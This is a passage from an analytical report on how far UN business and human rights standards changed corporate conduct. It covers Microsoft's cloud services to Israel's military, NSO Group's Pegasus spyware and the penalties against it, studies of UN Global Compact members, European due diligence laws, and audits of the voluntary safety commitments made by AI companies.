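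On 7 May, EFF, Access Now, Amnesty International and two other groups wrote to Microsoft asking it to publish the inquiry's findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. Microsoft's June summary gave them less than they wanted. EFF had complained that Microsoft had not said exactly which services it suspended, and the summary refers only to "specific cloud storage and AI services and technologies". The Decoder noted that the summary left out the departures from Microsoft Israel. Microsoft still sells the ministry software, translation and other cloud services.

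### Where the data went

Microsoft's decision may have changed little for the people whose calls Unit 8200 recorded. The Guardian reported that the data appeared to have left the Netherlands soon after its story, and its sources said the unit planned to move it to Amazon Web Services. Microsoft acknowledges reports that the ministry planned to transfer the data to a competitor. Globes reported that the ministry wanted to renew its Microsoft contract on a smaller scale at the end of 2026, and that military computing units had already moved large parts of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google.

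The move may still have hindered the military, whose engineers would have had to rebuild a system that Microsoft staff had reportedly helped to adapt, and which lost access to some of Microsoft's AI services. But if the data went to data centres in Israel, European regulators lost whatever power they had over it, and Microsoft lost the records that had allowed it to detect a breach of its terms. The Guiding Principles recommend that companies try to use their leverage before ending a business relationship, but Microsoft had little leverage over a customer with two other large suppliers.

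Facebook was in a much stronger position in Myanmar than Microsoft was in Israel. The generals could open accounts elsewhere, but they could not take almost 12 million followers with them, and most people in the country had no comparable platform, so a ban by one company was a serious loss to the army. Microsoft's refusal would have had a comparable effect only if Amazon and Google had refused the same work. The Guiding Principles already ask every supplier to meet the same standard, which would prevent such work from moving to another supplier if all of them followed it. IHRB found a similar contrast among AI suppliers, where Anthropic refused some of the Pentagon's terms while Palantir defended its military work.

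## Spyware makers and the call for a moratorium

Spyware is made to break into a particular person's phone and copy what is there, whereas Microsoft sells Azure to businesses of every kind and found out late what one customer was doing with it. Spyware makers sell to governments, which say they need the software to catch criminals and terrorists, but some have used it against journalists and opponents. The industry is a hard test for the Guiding Principles because its companies have no consumer brands to protect and their customers insist on secrecy.

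### The complaint against Gamma

Campaigners tried a complaint procedure several years before the UN paid the industry much attention. In 2013 Privacy International, a British group, and others filed a complaint about Gamma, a German-British company that marketed the spyware FinSpy. They alleged that Bahrain's government had used Gamma's technology against its opponents. The complaint went to the UK's National Contact Point, which handles complaints under the OECD guidelines. Because those guidelines incorporate the Guiding Principles, the contact point was in effect applying the Principles to a named company.

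The contact point accepted the complaint that June. Neither side had given it direct evidence that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it thought Bahraini activists might have been targets of Gamma's product, and that this possibility raised enough questions about the company's due diligence. In December 2014 it published a final statement with several recommendations. More than four years later, David Kaye found no evidence that Gamma had carried out any of them or even acknowledged the statement. Germany's contact point had rejected an almost identical complaint against the company Trovicor for lack of evidence about the company's presence in Bahrain.

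Privacy International won an official finding, but Gamma could ignore it because a contact point cannot penalise a company or make it hand over sales records. Prosecutors have such powers, and FinFisher, the German company behind FinSpy, filed for insolvency in 2022 while Munich prosecutors were investigating it for exporting spyware to Turkey without a licence.

### Kaye's call for a moratorium

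Kaye applied human rights law to content moderation in 2018, then turned to spyware in the UN Human Rights Council's *Surveillance and human rights* (2019). He drew on 11 submissions from governments, 33 from civil society and a two-day consultation in Bangkok. He found that almost everything the public knew about the spyware trade came from journalists and from researchers such as Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that examines hacked phones. Citizen Lab had traced NSO Group's Pegasus spyware to 45 countries.

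Spyware companies told critics that they vetted customers, but Kaye saw no reason to believe them without evidence. Hacking Team, a rival of NSO, had advertised an outside panel that reviewed its sales. According to Citizen Lab, the panel appeared to have been a single law firm whose advice the company did not always follow. Kaye concluded that the industry's self-regulation seemed to lack substance.

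He therefore asked governments to stop exporting, selling, using or servicing private surveillance tools until safeguards that met human rights standards were in place. He also asked companies to stop selling and supporting the tools until they could show convincing evidence of due diligence, transparency and accountability. Once sales resumed, he wanted governments to refuse an export licence to any company that could not regularly show that it followed the Guiding Principles. This would have hardened a voluntary standard into a condition of staying in business.

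Israel went on licensing NSO's exports. Two years after Kaye's report, NSO had 60 customers in 40 countries.

### NSO adopts the Guiding Principles

NSO announced a human rights policy on 10 September 2019, about eleven weeks after Kaye presented his call for a moratorium in Geneva, but the order of earlier events suggests that his report was not the cause. Novalpina Capital, a private equity firm, was buying control of NSO early that year, and a coalition that included Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Privacy International pressed Novalpina in letters in February and April. On 15 May Novalpina promised a new benchmark "in full compliance with the UN Guiding Principles", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Novalpina Capital's reply to NGO coalition letter* (2019). The Guiding Principles shaped that promise, but campaigners had used them to obtain it before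 Kaye published anything on the industry, since his report is dated 28 May.

NSO Group's *Human Rights Policy* (2019) commits the company to due diligence at every stage from product development to maintenance. Kaye had listed ten things a spyware company should do at a minimum, and the policy covers some much better than others.

| What Kaye asked for | What NSO promised |
|---|---|
| Make respect for human rights a condition of sale and support | Contracts that limit use to serious crime and terrorism and forbid human rights violations |
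| Build in ways to detect misuse and shut the product off | Logging and alerts, with power to suspend or end a customer's use |
| Run regular audits and publish the key findings | Periodic review by outside experts, with no promise to publish what they find |
| Report misuse to oversight bodies | Cooperation with state investigations, with no promise to report misuse |
| Let victims complain and have the complaint independently assessed | A complaints channel, with NSO deciding whether to investigate |
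| Provide compensation, apologies or other redress | Remedy left to the state that used the product |

NSO accepted the measures it could run on its own, but left out or weakened those that would have let an outsider check its work or a victim claim money from it. The company's publicity did not show this. NSO told the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it was the only company in the cyber sector with policies that "meet the Guiding Principles". Amnesty International doubted from the start that the policy would change anything. Amnesty's Israeli spokesman argued that Israeli law would not let NSO follow the UN principles, according to Calcalist's *NSO Commits to U.N. Human Rights Principles*.

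From 2019 onwards, NSO and Novalpina also exchanged letters with Kaye and campaign groups, and made further commitments in them. Amnesty International (2021) and other groups later compared these commitments with what they described as failures to carry them out. Kaye received replies, which most Special Rapporteurs writing to companies do not. Campaigners could quote the commitments back at NSO, but the letters did not give Kaye or anyone else a way to inspect a contract.

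### What NSO discloses, and who checks it

NSO Group gave its fullest figures in its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021), dated 30 June. Half of its customers were intelligence agencies, and most of the rest were police forces. It said it had turned down more than $300 million in sales after human rights reviews and would not sell to more than 55 countries, some because of corruption or legal restrictions. It also said that allegations of misuse over three years amounted to less than 0.5 per cent of customers' uses of Pegasus.

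That last figure is almost worthless as a measure of abuse. People rarely discover that spyware has been on their phones, so most misuse never becomes an allegation, and NSO did not publish the number of uses. An attack from the same three years provides a rough check. In 2019 WhatsApp, the messaging service owned by Facebook, discovered an attack with Pegasus on about 1,400 devices and said that at least 100 of the targets, or about 7 per cent, were human rights defenders, journalists or other members of civil society. The two percentages measure different things, but a company relying on complaints could easily report the lower one even if the higher one were true.

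NSO disclosed less in later years. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) reports in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO’s transparency claims* that NSO said it had suspended or dropped six customers in 2022 and 2023, at a cost of $57 million. For 2024, it reported three investigations, one customer cut off and more than $20 million in business refused. For 2025, it gave no such figures, although it described the period as "a new phase of accountability".

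All these numbers come from NSO. A committee of the company's board oversees its human rights programme. Export authorities in Israel, Bulgaria and Cyprus license its products, which NSO presents as a further safeguard. Natalia Krapiva of Access Now told The Record that Israel had approved sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Azerbaijan, Serbia and Rwanda. Export authorities also weigh their governments' diplomatic interests, and no independent auditor publishes checks on them or on NSO.

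For years NSO refused to name its customers, citing confidentiality. Then, at a hearing in WhatsApp's lawsuit, its lawyer named Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as customers and said that at least eight appeared in the evidence, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. None of NSO's transparency reports had disclosed as much about its customers.

### What researchers found on phones

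On 18 July 2021, less than three weeks after NSO's first transparency report, a consortium of news organisations and security researchers published the Pegasus Project. The consortium found that NSO's technology had reached dozens of phones belonging to journalists, activists, businesspeople and private citizens, according to The Daily Beast's *Spyware Firm’s Claims That It Can’t Target Americans Don’t Add Up* (2021). Some of those attacks may have predated the 2019 policy, so the investigation alone does not prove that the policy failed.

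More recent cases can't be explained that way. The Hacker News' *Pegasus Zero-Click Spyware Exploit Infects Serbian Student Movement Member's iPhone* (2026) describes infections in December 2025 and January 2026 that did not require the victim to tap on anything. In *Targeting Democracy* (2026), Citizen Lab found "with high confidence" that an attacker had used Pegasus that year against Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of the student movement. Popa's *EU urged to act after Pegasus hit its spyware inquiry* (2026) reports that campaigners have demanded action from the European Commission because Pegasus hit a member of the European Parliament's own spyware inquiry.

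Forensic evidence shows what was on a phone, but it rarely shows which agency put it there and can't show what NSO did next. The company may have cut off the customer responsible in Serbia, as its policy allows, but it has not published figures that would show whether it did. The Serbian cases do establish that more than six years of due diligence on NSO's own terms did not stop customers from using Pegasus on people who were plainly not terrorists.

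### Whether NSO runs Pegasus

NSO stated in its policy that it did not operate its products and had no access to the data they collected. If customers alone run Pegasus, NSO can argue that it is only linked to their abuses, though it designed the tool and knew the risk. But if NSO takes part in the attacks, it contributes to the harm and owes the remedy that its policy leaves to governments.

Kirchgaessner (2024), in *NSO Group’s alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link*, reported that documents from the WhatsApp case showed NSO, rather than its government customers, operating the spyware. NSO denied this. In December 2026 the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, alleged that NSO "had full access" to what Poland's previous government had collected by spying on him and others. Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, reports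 that NSO did not respond. The court documents are stronger evidence than Tusk's claim, which he made on social media as a victim accusing his political rivals. Amnesty International told Starks that NSO's internal papers also showed that the company ran the infrastructure that delivers Pegasus and monitored customers' systems.

### Where the penalties came from

In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. According to Tech Policy Press, the department said it did this because NSO had supplied spyware to foreign governments that "maliciously" targeted journalists, activists and others. The Intercept (2023) called the listing an existential threat to the company. NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying in the United States from 2020 to 2024, which suggests it took the listing seriously. In March 2023 President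 Joe Biden signed an executive order that shut NSO out of a market it badly wanted, by barring federal agencies from using commercial spyware that endangered US security or that foreign governments had used to abuse human rights.

WhatsApp's lawsuit, filed in October 2019, took longer. Rijo (2026), in *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, traces it through to a finding of liability in December 2024 and a jury award in May 2025 of $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October Judge Phyllis Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation:

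9 × $444,719 ≈ $4.0 million.

The judge cut the punitive award by almost 98 per cent, leaving less than NSO had spent on lobbying. The injunction she issued the same day matters more. It bars NSO from creating WhatsApp accounts and from making or selling any technology that interacts with the service without permission, and it orders the company to destroy code that depends on WhatsApp.

Even a court order can be hard to enforce. In June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, citing a Meta investigator who had linked 23 new accounts to NSO. WhatsApp would not reveal how the investigator had made the link, because NSO could have used the explanation to hide better. On 16 October Hamilton refused the request for lack of "clear and convincing evidence", but did not find that NSO had obeyed the order. In *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley,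 2026), Krapiva said that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity" for the industry. Apple had dropped its own lawsuit against NSO in 2024 over a similar worry about disclosure.

People whose phones were hacked have done worse in court than the platforms have. On 30 September 2026 a federal court dismissed a case brought by journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The institute, which represents them, plans to appeal. Paganini's *Predator, Pegasus and Graphite* (2026) reports that European governments have invoked national security against victims' claims and that cases have dragged on for years. Poland is an exception; prosecutors there said in December 2026 that they had charged nine people over the use of Pegasus.

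In April 2025 a group of states also endorsed a voluntary code of practice on buying, using and regulating commercial hacking tools, under the Pall Mall Process led by Britain and France. The code addresses governments, so a spyware company can't breach it. NSO now advertises its part in the process as evidence of good conduct, but critics told The Record that it doesn't deserve the credit.

### How much the UN texts contributed

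None of these penalties depended on a UN text. WhatsApp won on American computer crime statutes and its own terms of service, which both long predate Kaye's report. The Entity List exists to protect national security and foreign policy, and Commerce acted four months after the Pegasus Project. Commerce's complaint about attacks on journalists and activists matches Kaye's, but by 2021 newspapers around the world were making the same complaint with new evidence. A proposal to put human rights conditions into European export controls was made in 2016, well before his report.

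The clearest official use of a UN text is guidance that the US State Department published in September 2020, advising exporters on how to apply the Guiding Principles to surveillance products sold to foreign governments. NSO said in its 2021 report that it planned to compare its own procedures with "recent U.S. guidance". The guidance was advisory and did not impose the licence condition that Kaye wanted.

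The moratorium survived mainly as a campaign demand. Amnesty International repeated it in 2021. In 2023, when the American Bar Association was considering a resolution for a spyware moratorium, Kaye (2023) himself wrote a letter that relied on the 2019 report and disputed some of the arguments NSO had sent to the association's international law section that April. NSO probably still took the idea seriously, since it argued against it, but the association has no power to suspend export licences.

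### NSO and the market in 2026

An American group led by the Hollywood producer Robert Simonds bought control of NSO in a deal worth tens of millions of dollars, according to *NSO Group Acquired*, a blog post that quotes TechCrunch. NSO's executive chairman, David Friedman, was Donald Trump's ambassador to Israel and wants to sell to American police forces. Biden's order binds only federal agencies, so it would not stop a city from buying Pegasus. The Entity List is the larger obstacle, and in June 2026 The Straits Times' *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO* (2026) still described NSO as blacklisted.

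The blacklisting hurt NSO but did not shrink the spyware trade. The number of American investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024, according to a study by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, described in *US investors in spyware firms nearly tripled in 2024*. One of them invested in the maker of Candiru, which has been on the Entity List as long as NSO has. In March 2024, the United States also sanctioned people and companies behind Intellexa, which makes the rival spyware Predator. That September, US officials said Intellexa had kept selling, and they sanctioned more of its executives. The Record reported that Washington has since lifted some of those sanctions.

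## Studies with comparison groups, and what binding law added

Nobody can observe what NSO would have done without the Guiding Principles. Statistical studies can better estimate the effect of a UN text by comparing many companies that took it up with similar companies that did not. Most of these studies are about the UN Global Compact, and most of the companies in it are outside the technology sector.

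The Compact, launched in 2000, differs from the Guiding Principles in that companies choose to join it, much as AI developers choose to sign safety commitments. To join, a company's chief executive sends a letter supporting ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. The company must then submit a progress report every year, which the Compact does not verify. Until 2009, a member could go four years without reporting before the Compact removed it.

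### What changed at companies that joined

Berliner and Prakash (2014), in *"Bluewashing" the Firm?*, followed 2,950 listed US companies from 2000 to 2010, of which only 42 were members of the UN Global Compact. They measured outcomes with data from KLD, a service that rates companies for investors. KLD scored each company 1 or 0 on every item in a list of "strengths" and a list of "concerns". Strengths include having a recycling programme or a human rights policy, even one that achieves little. Concerns include hazardous waste, heavy emissions and major labour controversies among suppliers. Berliner and Prakash treat strengths as cheap to acquire and concerns as expensive to remove. They cite earlier research which found that KLD's environmental concerns track actual pollution, while its environmental strengths do not.

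Members already had more strengths and more concerns than other companies before they joined, so Berliner and Prakash compared how much each group's ratings changed over the same years. They repeated the comparison using only non-members that resembled the members. The table gives the extra change among members, relative to non-members, in standard deviations, a measure of how much companies' ratings vary around the average. A rise in concerns is a change for the worse.

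| Comparison | Strengths | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| All non-members | +1.45 | +0.71 |
| Non-members of similar size and profit | +0.96 | +0.49 |
| Similar non-members in the same sector | +0.89 | +0.36 |
| Membership predicted from other companies' decisions to join | +5.08 | +3.53 |

Joining the UN Global Compact was associated with about one extra strength out of nine and about half an extra concern out of eleven. Berliner and Prakash conclude that members took the cheap steps, avoided the expensive ones, and enjoyed the goodwill that comes with the UN's name.

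The results are good evidence that membership did not improve these companies' records, but weaker evidence that it made them worse. A company may join because it expects criticism, and matching on size, profit and sector cannot detect that. The estimates in the last row of the table are meant to address this problem by predicting whether a company would join from the number of companies in its industry that had joined, in the United States and in seven other countries. The method works only if those other companies' decisions have no other connection with the company's own record. An industry-wide scandal would break that condition if it both pushed companies to join and worsened their records. The estimates in that row are also several times larger than the others, which suggests that they reflect more than membership.

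Another difficulty is that many members had belonged for only a few years when the data ended, and a company cannot quickly remove labour abuses from its suppliers' factories.

Berliner and Prakash blame the Compact's lack of monitoring, and they cite Responsible Care, a voluntary programme run by the chemical industry, as support. Its members did no better on pollution than other companies while nobody checked them. Later research found that members began to pollute less than non-members after the programme introduced outside monitoring in 2005. Only 13 per cent of the voluntary programmes that companies run with governments or international bodies have any capacity for monitoring, according to figures in Thrall (2021), *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responses to Stakeholder Complaints*.

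A later count of Compact members shows the same gap between policy and practice, though it had no comparison group. According to the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which drew on the Compact's 2020 progress report, nine in ten members had human rights policies, but fewer than a third monitored their performance and a fifth carried out impact assessments.

### Whether members answer their critics

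Thrall argues that researchers have been measuring the wrong things. Adopting a policy is too easy to prove much, and conditions at distant suppliers change too slowly to show an effect within a few years. Thrall considers a public reply to an accusation a better measure, because head office controls it and replying carries the risk of drawing more attention to the accusation. Like Kamminga's study, Thrall's used the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's records of which companies answered its letters, but it covered only the world's largest multinationals.

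After adjusting for other differences, Thrall found that Compact members were 14.6 percentage points more likely to reply than non-members, with a plausible range of 5.2 to 24. Thrall also examined accusations that named at least four companies. Companies named in the same accusation faced the same complaint from the same critic, so differences in the seriousness of the charge cannot explain who replied. Members were still more likely to reply.

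Thrall argues that the UN's name makes replying safer, because a member can present the alleged abuse as a lapse in an otherwise good record. Many members mentioned the Compact in their replies, even when it had nothing to do with the complaint. This explanation helps reconcile Thrall's results with Berliner and Prakash's finding, because members may talk to their critics more often partly because the UN's name helps them defend themselves, whether or not they have changed anything else.

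### How voters respond to a UN standard

A survey experiment can avoid self-selection because the researchers decide at random who hears about the UN text. *Public Demand for Extraterritorial Environmental and Social Public Goods Provision* (Rudolph, Kolcava and Bernauer, 2022) reports a survey of 3,010 Swiss voters in November 2018, two years before a referendum on making Swiss companies liable for harm abroad. Half first read a short summary of the Guiding Principles, which mentioned that the Principles are not binding. All then chose between pairs of invented policies that required companies either to attend round tables, to publish a report on risks, or to publish a report and also be liable in Swiss courts.

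Voters who had not read the summary were 5 points more likely to choose a policy with liability than one with round tables. Among those who had read it, the gap was 12 points, because support for round tables was 3.4 points lower and support for liability was 3.6 points higher. Readers were also less likely to think that liability would put Swiss companies at a disadvantage.

The average effect obscures differences among voters, since the summary reduced support for strict rules among those who cared least about the environment and about conditions in poorer countries. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the UN's endorsement from the effect of the Principles' content, because voters read about both together. The result suggests that a UN text can help campaigners win votes for a law, but the experiment tested voters rather than investors, customers or managers, so it provides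 little evidence about whether the text would persuade a company's board.

### Due diligence before there was a general law

*Study on due diligence requirements through the supply chain* (Smit, Bright and colleagues, 2020), published by the European Commission, surveyed companies while due diligence was still mostly voluntary, and 334 companies of all sizes and sectors replied. About 37 per cent said they carried out due diligence covering all human rights and environmental impacts, compared with 43 per cent of those with more than 1,000 employees. Another 34 per cent said they did so only in certain areas, such as health and safety. Only about 16 per cent covered their whole value chain, meaning customers as well as suppliers.

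These figures are probably too high. The percentages correspond to 175 answers, so about half of the 334 companies apparently did not answer the question. The respondents described their own practices, and several organisations had asked to take part because the subject interested them. Smit and colleagues warn that outside assessments show lower figures. In 2019 the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, which is based on companies' public documents, gave no points on due diligence to nearly half of the companies it assessed. Some of the difference arises because companies do not publish everything they do, but after nine years of the Guiding Principles, many large companies clearly still lacked a full process.

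The companies said they carried out due diligence mainly because of risks to their reputation and the expectations of investors and consumers. They chose legal requirements as a reason least often, presumably because few existed. When they acted, they relied most on contract clauses, codes of conduct and audits, and least on ending a business relationship or selling an investment.

### What the laws took from the Guiding Principles

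According to Smit and colleagues, the French law of 2017 is based on the Guiding Principles' concept of due diligence. The German law of 2021 and the EU due diligence directive of 2024 use the same steps. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is less directly connected to the Principles. Its preamble lists them among the standards that large platforms should consider when they apply their own rules. The Act's requirement to assess risks to fundamental rights resembles due diligence but covers only services offered in the EU. According to Geneva Academy's *Engaging Policy Makers on Tech Regulation using the UNGPs*, OHCHR used a draft of the Act as an example for its planned tool for checking technology laws.

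| Law | Who must comply | Steps shared with the Guiding Principles | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2017 | Companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Map risks to people, act on them, monitor the results, run an alert system | Courts, when someone with an interest sues |
| Germany, 2021 | Companies with 1,000 employees in Germany (3,000 in 2023) | Adopt a policy, analyse risks, prevent harm, take complaints, report | A federal agency, with fines |
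| Digital Services Act, 2022 | Platforms and search engines with 45 million monthly users in the EU | Assess risks yearly and before major launches, reduce them, report | European Commission, with fines of up to 6 per cent of turnover |
| EU directive, as adopted in 2024 | Companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover | Find, prevent and end harm, consult those affected, take complaints, provide remedy | National authorities with fines, and courts |

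The laws add penalties, but they also narrow the standard by exempting smaller companies. A small spyware maker could fall below every threshold in the table even if it had the worst record in its industry. The German law narrows the standard further by requiring a company to look beyond its direct suppliers only when it has specific reasons to suspect abuse.

### What happened under the French and German laws

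French companies have had to publish "vigilance plans" since 2018. A review for the French economy ministry in 2020 found that the plans varied widely in quality and that the state had no definitive list of the companies that had to publish one. In December 2023, in the first ruling on the substance of a plan, a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal company, to map its risks more precisely, base its checks on subcontractors on that map, and consult unions about its alert system. The court refused the union's request to order specific protective measures, because choosing them was the company's job. An appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. The union had obtained an enforceable order to improve a procedure, which no one could have obtained under the Guiding Principles, but the order did not require La Poste to treat any worker differently.

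In at least one case, the German law came closer to changing what companies did. In 2023 truck drivers, mostly from Georgia and Uzbekistan, went on strike at Gräfenhausen, a motorway stop near Frankfurt, because their Polish employer owed them wages. The federal agency questioned German companies whose goods the trucks carried, and the drivers ended the strike that September after receiving money. They had also gone on hunger strike and attracted national news coverage, so the law was one of several pressures.

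An agency cannot follow every supply chain this closely. A regulator could learn about abuses from the victims, from organisations speaking for them, or from its own investigations. NomoGaia, a non-profit that studies companies' effects on human rights, argues in its *Disclosure Report 2025* (2026) that none of these is a realistic basis for enforcement. Company reports could fill some of the gap, but in September 2025 the German cabinet approved a bill to abolish the reporting duty and limit fines to serious violations.

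Researchers could better test the French law's effect by comparing companies just above its 5,000-employee threshold with companies just below, since the two groups should be much alike apart from the legal duty. But the law covers only a few hundred companies, so few would be near the threshold. Large companies also pass their obligations on to smaller suppliers through contracts, which would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the effect.

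### Risk assessments by online platforms

The Digital Services Act is the best test of what binding law adds for technology companies. From 2023, it required the largest platforms to assess their risks, and the first reports were published in November 2024. A coalition of campaign groups reviewed them in 2025 and found that the platforms wrote mostly about harmful posts and much less about their own design choices, such as recommendation systems. The coalition also found too little data to judge whether the platforms' countermeasures worked, and few signs that the platforms had consulted the people at risk. OHCHR had made similar complaints about voluntary due diligence in 2022. The law had made the platforms produce and publish assessments, but these were not yet informative.

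The requirement to assess a product before launching it has had a clearer effect. In April 2024 TikTok released TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings within weeks because TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction, particularly for children, before the launch. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them throughout the EU.

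The Guiding Principles also recommend such an assessment, but the Oversight Board could not make Meta carry one out for its rule changes of January 2025. TikTok's change in conduct followed directly from a missing assessment, although it involved only one product, which the company may have given up easily because it was new and earned little.

The Commission has rarely used its power to fine. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges and a lack of openness about advertising and data, not for a poor risk assessment.

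### Cutting back the EU directive

Seventy per cent of the businesses in the 2020 survey agreed that an EU-wide due diligence duty could benefit them, according to EU Reporter's *Commission study shows the need for EU-level legislation on due diligence* (2020). Many wanted their competitors to follow the same rules and wanted clarity about what the law required. In April 2020 Didier Reynders, the EU's justice commissioner, presented the findings and announced that the Commission would propose a due diligence law, as Smit and Bright (2020) recount in *Human Rights and Environmental Due Diligence as a Standard of Care*.

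The EU adopted the directive in 2024. Less than a year later, in February 2025, the Commission proposed cuts, arguing that European companies needed simpler rules to compete. Parliament and the member states first postponed the directive, then agreed on the main changes in December 2025 and completed them early in 2026. The directive now covers only companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and they have until July 2029 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover. The changes also removed the EU-wide civil liability rules, which would have let victims sue on common terms in any member state, so victims depend on each country's own law.

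In *Buffering rights* (2022), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a campaign group, urged the EU to strengthen civil liability, particularly for technology companies, and to require companies to consult affected people as part of due diligence.

The change closest to the Guiding Principles lets companies concentrate on the areas where harm is most likely, instead of mapping their whole supply chain in detail. The Principles' commentary gives companies with many suppliers similar advice, though it also ranks risks by severity. The higher thresholds and the loss of common liability rules have no such basis in the UN text.

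### Did soft law prepare the way for hard law, or delay it?

Later laws took much of their content from the Guiding Principles. Respondents to the 2020 survey who disagreed about penalties still agreed that any law should use the Principles' definition of due diligence, because they thought a new one would be vaguer. Without a text that companies had already accepted, legislators would have had to negotiate the definition as well as the penalties.

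The survey also contains evidence consistent with a delaying effect. Industry associations generally preferred voluntary guidelines to a new law, citing the influence of existing soft law. Many individual multinationals disagreed. The argument did not stop the Commission, which announced its law within months. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 rested mainly on an argument about competitiveness, which opponents could have made even if the Guiding Principles had never existed.

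The Swiss case shows both effects in more detail. Campaigners drew on the Principles to propose making companies liable for harm abroad, and early polls showed overwhelming support. Parliament then prepared a milder alternative, which would take effect if the proposal failed and required companies to report but did not make them liable. In November 2020, 50.7 per cent of voters backed the stricter proposal, but it did not win a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's states, so the milder version became law. Rudolph and colleagues say public pressure forced parliament to act, but they also describe the alternative as a strategy to weaken support for the stricter proposal.

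By contrast, the same three researchers found that companies' own initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulation. Their study of public opinion around the referendum, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), agrees with the American experiments of Malhotra and colleagues. Yet reading about the Guiding Principles made the average Swiss voter more inclined to support strict rules. A plausible explanation is that a company programme suggests someone is already dealing with the problem, while a UN standard gives people something to measure companies against. The risk of delay therefore seems greater when companies can present their own promises as the solution than when a public body has set a standard they have yet to meet.

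## Audits of the safety commitments AI companies made

Companies' own promises weakened support for regulation in the Swiss and American experiments, so it matters whether companies keep them. AI developers have made three main rounds of public promises to governments since 2023, and outside researchers have checked the first two in some detail.

### What the companies promised

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies promised to attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. They also promised to share information about risks with one another and with governments, and to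 protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone who copies them run the model. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models can and cannot do, study harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The White House's three-page text did not define what would count as keeping any of these promises.

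The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul on 21 May 2024, were more specific. Sixteen companies signed, including most of the large American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung, and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai. They agreed to assess the risks of their models, set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and explain what they would do if a model reached one. If they could not keep a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all", as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). They also had to publish a safety framework covering all this before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Four more companies joined later, making 20.

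At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, developers of the most advanced models and Indian companies such as Sarvam agreed to the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to produce evidence on how people use AI, to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and to test models in more languages and local settings (Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026)). Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described these as safety commitments, but a company could keep both without checking whether its model can help someone make a weapon. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) saw the summit as shifting the global agenda from AI safety towards adoption and development.

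### Turning a promise into questions

Four researchers audited the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and judged every company on each one. They used only public evidence, and for indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship as of 31 December 2024.

Three indicators measure compliance with the commitment on model weights: whether a company keeps the weights in a suitably secure environment, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff whose jobs require it. The table shows the five model developers that met at least one.

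| Indicator | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure environment for weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Programme to detect insider threats | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Access only for staff who need it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 33% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

Anthropic failed the third indicator because its safety framework described tools for managing access in general but did not state that these tools restricted access to the weights. The company may well have had such a restriction, but the researchers wanted a public statement of it.

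The other 11 companies scored zero, so the average for the commitment was

(33 + 67 + 33 + 67 + 67) ÷ 16 ≈ 17 per cent.

One of the 11 zeros went to Palantir, which does not build frontier models and so has no weights to protect. In their detailed tables, the researchers instead gave Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23 per cent. The average therefore depends partly on how auditors score a promise that made little sense for the company that signed it.

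The researchers acknowledged that complete openness about security arrangements could help thieves. But at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could presumably disclose as much.

### What the scores were

The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI met the most, 25 of 30 (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent), Google (77 per cent) and Microsoft (73 per cent). Apple met four (13 per cent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites the audit's finding that companies had kept their earlier promises unevenly.

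Labelling AI-generated content had the highest average score, 92 per cent. The researchers gave full marks by default to the half of signatories that made no models that produce sound or images. The eight companies that did make them still averaged about 84 per cent, higher than the average for any other commitment. Many of these eight use a shared industry standard for attaching a record of origin to a file, which probably made the promise easier to keep.

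Default marks added little to Anthropic's score, which would have been 77 per cent without them. Palantir, however, received seven of its points from default marks.

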